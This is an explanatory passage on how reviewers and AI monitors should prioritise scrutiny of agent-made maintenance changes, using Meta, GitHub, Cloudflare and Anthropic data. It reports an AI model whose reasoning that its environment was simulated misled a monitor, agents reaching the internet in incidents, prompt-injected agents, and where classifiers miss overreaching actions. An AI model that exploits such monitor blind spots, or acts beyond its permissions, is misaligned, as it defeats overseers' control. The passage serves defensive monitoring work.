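Blocking manifest edits by default stops an agent from doing one of its most common maintenance jobs. It also conflicts with GitHub's feature for assigning Dependabot alerts to agents, since fixing an alert usually means editing a manifest. GitHub therefore lets the owner of a workflow designed for updates explicitly allow these edits. Blocking them is a sensible default for a workflow that writes documentation or sorts bug reports, because it has little reason to change a dependency, and an outsider's instructions might be the cause if it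 tries.

Deciding when to require human approval is harder for a workflow that only updates dependencies. Requiring it for every version bump is safer in theory, but bots and agents propose many updates, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people check less closely as requests accumulate. It would probably be better to let the agent make simple bumps within a short list of files, and require approval for new dependencies and any change that touches a workflow.

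Delaying updates also leaves projects running old code with known flaws for longer. GitHub therefore exempts security updates, which Dependabot still proposes immediately. The exemption depends on a published vulnerability, so an attacker shouldn't be able to get a release through early just by calling it a security fix. But a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported yet will be delayed like any other update.

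A three-day delay matters little for most projects, especially since agents sometimes choose versions that are far older. But a waiting rule can conflict with a tool like YUL, which steers agents toward the newest release. Developers who want both would need to request the newest version that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for security fixes.

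## How should a monitor decide which chores to examine more closely?

A monitor should look most closely at changes that can affect secrets, releases or many users' machines, regardless of their titles or who proposed them. It should also check a random sample of all other changes. Fixed rules can block or delay some changes automatically, but a person or an AI model still has to judge most of the rest, and capacity for careful review is limited. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes proposed per developer at Meta had risen 51 percent in a year, while the share reviewed within a day was falling.

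### Grading by what a change can reach

A change's title is weak evidence of what the change does, because whoever makes the change writes the title. The author's name is only slightly better, because past attackers used stolen tokens, false names and, in the xz backdoor, a carefully earned reputation. A prompt injection can also steer a trusted agent.

It's harder to disguise what a change touches. Code that steals a project's release credentials has to run somewhere that has them, so either the diff or the outside code it brings in has to connect to that place.

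File names are a reasonable but crude first guide to how much a change can affect. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta once had experts list sensitive folders and then blocked every change to them during busy periods. This delayed even edits to comments, and the experts had to keep updating the list. Two workflow files can also differ enormously in what they affect, for example if one publishes releases and the other only checks spelling.

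Newer systems use more than the file path. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* is a plan to rate each proposed change by how many services it affects, whether it alters behavior or only appearance, and whether it touches login code, encryption or CI settings. The rating would only inform reviewers and would not block changes.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries website traffic, uses up to seven specialized AI reviewers on a change. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), changes of ten lines or fewer normally get a light review, but any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full one. A tiny change can do a lot of damage, like the stray character in xz's build check, so a project copying this scheme should also count build specifications as sensitive.

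If the glob update in js-wacz, for example, changes only the manifest and lock file, the monitor should mainly examine the new version of glob. If the update also edits a workflow that publishes releases, the monitor should examine the whole pull request as closely as it would any change to that workflow, even though "Update glob" is still a fair title.

A monitor should use a change's title and author only to raise the level of scrutiny. A "typo fix" that adds executable code deserves a closer look, and so does a change from an account created yesterday. A change to a release workflow shouldn't get an easier review because its title is dull or its author has a good record.

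### Meta's risk scores

Meta has the best-documented system for deciding which changes need more attention. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe incident, such as an outage. Abreu and colleagues took a language model already trained on Meta's code and past changes, and trained it further on changes labeled by whether they had caused an incident. The model bases its estimate on a change's title, test plan and code, and Meta can use the estimates to rank changes.

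They tested it on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, a period with 305 severe incidents, and compared it with a simpler statistical model then in use. They measured how many incidents Meta would have caught by holding back only the riskiest changes.

| Share of changes held | Incidents caught, older model | Incidents caught, best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
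| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Using the score at the 10 percent level means holding about 140 changes for each incident caught, compared with nearly 600 if changes were held at random. The score is therefore useful, but most of the changes it picks are false alarms, and at that level it misses more than half of the incidents.

Meta first used the scores to replace blanket freezes. Meta (2025) says that during one major event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact".

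The company has since tested whether extra review of risky changes helps, in a randomized trial that Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. Over five weeks, they gave an additional recommended reviewer to about half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 percent. Code authors who tried to proceed without the right approval saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

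Changes in the extra-review group drew 6 percent more comments, and authors abandoned 13 percent more of them. The number that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, and the time from proposal to completion grew by only 0.45 percent.

These results are encouraging, but none of them measures how many incidents were prevented. A lower score is only the model's assessment of the revised change. Reviewers' active time on each change rose by less than 1 percent, so the extra reviewer may have done little reading. Engineers also complained that the system often chose the wrong person. A later version favored people with recent experience of the code. The reviewers it recommended left more comments but also gave more approvals, which could be good or bad.

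Meta also uses the risk score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. Its RADAR system combines the score with fixed exclusions and an AI reviewer that must be highly confident a change is safe. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers undid them at a third of the rate. These results don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it selects the changes that looked safest to begin with.

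RADAR considers who made the change. Meta's AI maintenance tool works from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of task. Changes from an approved runbook with a clean 60-day record can skip human review if they fall in the safer half of the risk ranking, while changes written by a person must by default fall in the safest 5 percent. This may be reasonable for accidents, since a runbook that has worked thousands of times will probably work again. It is weaker protection against sabotage, since a saboteur like Jia Tan would easily have passed a 60-day test. Meta limits the danger by capping how many changes a runbook can release per day and by waiting before release so that a person can object.

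#### Accidents and sabotage

A project can copy Meta's method, but it should adapt the score before using it to look for sabotage, because the score was built for accidents. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows how the score can highlight the riskiest parts of a change. The paper gives test files a score of zero because tests rarely cause outages. That makes sense for accidents, but the xz attacker hid the backdoor in test files.

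Configuration changes are another gap. In 2025 Meta described its models for them as less developed than those for code, and Paraspatki and colleagues left them out of their trial. A score trained on past outages may also be a poor guide to detecting a change that steals credentials without breaking anything.

### Why most alarms would be false

Deliberately harmful changes are probably much rarer than accidents, so most of the changes that even a good monitor flags will be innocent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 maintenance changes is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful changes and 2 percent of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it would flag an average of about 200 innocent ones and 0.9 harmful ones, so a flagged change would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful.

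This monitor would still be worth having. Someone reading only the flagged changes would read 2 percent of all changes and have a 90 percent chance of seeing the harmful one. But they would have to read it as carefully as the first flagged change, after perhaps 150 false alarms.

Cutting false alarms would improve the monitor most. Perfect detection would catch only 0.1 more harmful changes on average, while lowering the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.4 percent would reduce the number of false alarms from 200 to 40.

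That lower figure is realistic for at least one task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The slower second stage, which reconsiders only what the first flagged, reduced this to 0.4 percent.

The second stage also raised the share of real overreaching actions that the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, though Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test on. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Monitors of maintenance work could easily make the same mistake, because the agent usually has permission to do the chore. For example, a monitor might wrongly treat a request to update dependencies as permission to add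 a new release workflow.

These rates are for individual actions such as commands, and a pull request may be harder to judge. But they show that a first check that takes little compute, followed by a careful second one, can keep the number of alarms manageable.

### Where an extra hour of review is worth most

A team with limited time can estimate the value of an extra hour of review, for one kind of chore, with a simple formula:

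p × L × (d2 − d1) / t

Let p be the chance that a change of this kind is harmful, and L the loss if it gets through. The current check catches a harmful change with probability d1. Extra review would raise this to d2 and take t hours per change. The figures below are invented.

| | CI/CD edit | Documentation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss (L) | $2 million | $200,000 |
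| Detection now (d1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Detection with extra review (d2) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hours per change (t) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of an extra hour | $160 | $2 |

For the CI/CD edit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200. The extra review catches another 40 percent of harmful changes, which saves $80 on average. The review takes half an hour, so it saves $160 per hour of reviewer time. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the extra review is worth doing for CI/CD edits but not for documentation.

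The formula also shows why the chores with the most cover shouldn't always get the most reading. Another hour reading an unreadable test file will probably reveal nothing, so d2 − d1 is close to zero, and so is the value of that hour. Asking for the instructions that generate the file, or running an automatic comparison on a release archive, would be a better use of the time. A high-risk grade should therefore trigger the check most likely to find the problem, which isn't always another reader.

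#### The missing number

The least reliable number in the formula is p. Published incidents give a count of the harmful changes that someone noticed, but usually no count of the innocent changes of the same kind. Tests of AI agents don't give a reliable estimate either, because researchers often design them to bring out bad behavior. The true value also changes whenever attackers choose a new disguise or a company releases a new model.

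Even the rates of accidents, which companies investigate carefully, vary widely. Liu and colleagues say that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5 percent of the commits that Amazon's Prime Video released to users led to a formally reported incident, 25 times the rate at Meta. Much of the difference may come from what each company counts as an incident.

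A project can't easily measure p, its own rate of harmful changes. If reviewers examined 10,000 changes perfectly and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or it could be one in a million. At half an hour per change, the review would take 5,000 hours.

The ranking is less sensitive to p than the dollar values are. If both chances in the table are ten times too high, an hour of review is worth $16 for CI/CD edits and 20 cents for documentation. A team might then do less extra review overall, but CI/CD would still come first. Even if a documentation edit were as likely to be harmful as a CI/CD edit, an hour spent on CI/CD would be worth eight times as much. Most of that advantage comes from the possible loss, which a team can estimate from the secrets a workflow can reach and the number of people who use the program.

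A team can also measure detection directly, by planting harmless imitations of bad changes and counting how many its monitor catches. The maintainers have to agree first, which the Linux maintainers had not done in the University of Minnesota's experiment. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen its classifier, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

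### GitHub's AI threat detection

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an AI monitor in GitHub Agentic Workflows that runs after the agent finishes and before the system applies any of the agent's changes. The monitor reads the agent's patch, anything the agent is trying to post, and the workflow's instructions. It then reports whether there are signs of prompt injection, whether the output exposes a secret, and whether the patch looks malicious.

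If any answer is yes, the system blocks all of the agent's output and gives the reasons. It also stops if the check breaks down, which is the safer choice. A less serious warning allows the pull request but requires human review before merging.

Giving the monitor the workflow's instructions is sensible, because the same edit can be normal in one workflow and strange in another. But the monitor still has to check whether an expected change is safe.

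By default, the monitor uses the same AI engine as the agent. A fresh review of the patch can catch a problem, especially if an outsider's text misled the agent, but two copies of a model may miss the same problems. Owners can choose a different engine and add ordinary scanners for secrets or known flaws. This seems worthwhile for any workflow allowed to edit dependencies or CI/CD files.

GitHub's documentation gives no figures for how many threats the monitor catches or how many innocent patches it blocks. It advises owners who get too many false alarms to add exclusions to the monitor's instructions. Each exclusion could also hide a real problem, so owners should keep exclusions narrow and retest the monitor after adding them.

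#### Effects over explanations

A monitor also has to decide how much to believe the agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. This is a good reason to judge a change by its effects rather than by the agent's reasoning about it.

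Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use an explanation to get approval for a workflow edit that would leak secrets.

A monitor shouldn't ignore the reasoning completely, though. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled would probably have caught the problem in the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, but only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. One solution is to run two checks. The first judges the actions alone, and the second reads the reasoning but can only add suspicion.

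### Fatigue, cost and harm that moves elsewhere

A common objection to closer monitoring is that people stop paying attention to alarms. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and Cloudflare says its first attempt at AI review produced many vague suggestions and reported errors that didn't exist. Liu and colleagues warn that inaccurate, unexplained results make engineers skeptical and less attentive to warnings.

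The objection is strong against flagging everything but weaker against grading, which can reduce the number of alarms. Showing reviewers where to look also helps. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two riskiest blocks of each change. In 53.85 percent of cases, the highlights covered the lines that had caused an outage, and reviewers had to read only about 26 percent of the changed lines. This lowers t in the formula. It could also lower detection if reviewers read only the highlighted blocks, since the highlights missed the faulty lines nearly half the time.

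Nobody has shown that reviewers keep paying attention to risk grades in the long run. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their five-week trial was too short to show how reviewers' habits change.

Cost is a more serious problem for small projects, because a lone maintainer can't train models or find another expert to read a risky change, as Meta can. The software is getting easier to run, though. *DRS-OSS* (2025) offers a free risk-scoring tool that can handle long changes on a single graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory, and Cloudflare uses a cheaper model to coordinate reviews of its smallest changes. A lone maintainer with a risk-scoring tool still has no second reader, so they should probably spend their time on workflows, build files and new dependencies, and let routine documentation through with little review.

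The hardest objection is that harmful changes may shift to whatever the monitor watches least. The formula treats p as fixed, but an attacker who knows that a project checks workflows closely has a reason to try something else. A steered agent, or one with a harmful goal of its own, might do the same.

The best approach is for the monitor to check a random sample of changes in every category, including the ones that look safest, as closely as it would check a risky change. Random checks are much better at exposing a repeated attack than at catching a single harmful change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project checks 5 percent of its documentation edits this way and catches 60 percent of the harmful ones it checks. A single harmful edit would have only a 3 percent chance of being caught. An attacker who made 50 of them would have a 78 percent chance of being caught at least once,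 and the project could then search for the rest.

Looking only where trouble seems likely can miss incidents, as happened in Anthropic's investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Claude had internet access in those too, and they included a fourth incident.

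Random checks also produce the kind of evidence needed to estimate p, because they include changes that nobody had a reason to suspect. Few projects handle enough changes to get a useful estimate alone, but many projects could pool their results if they recorded the checks in the same way.
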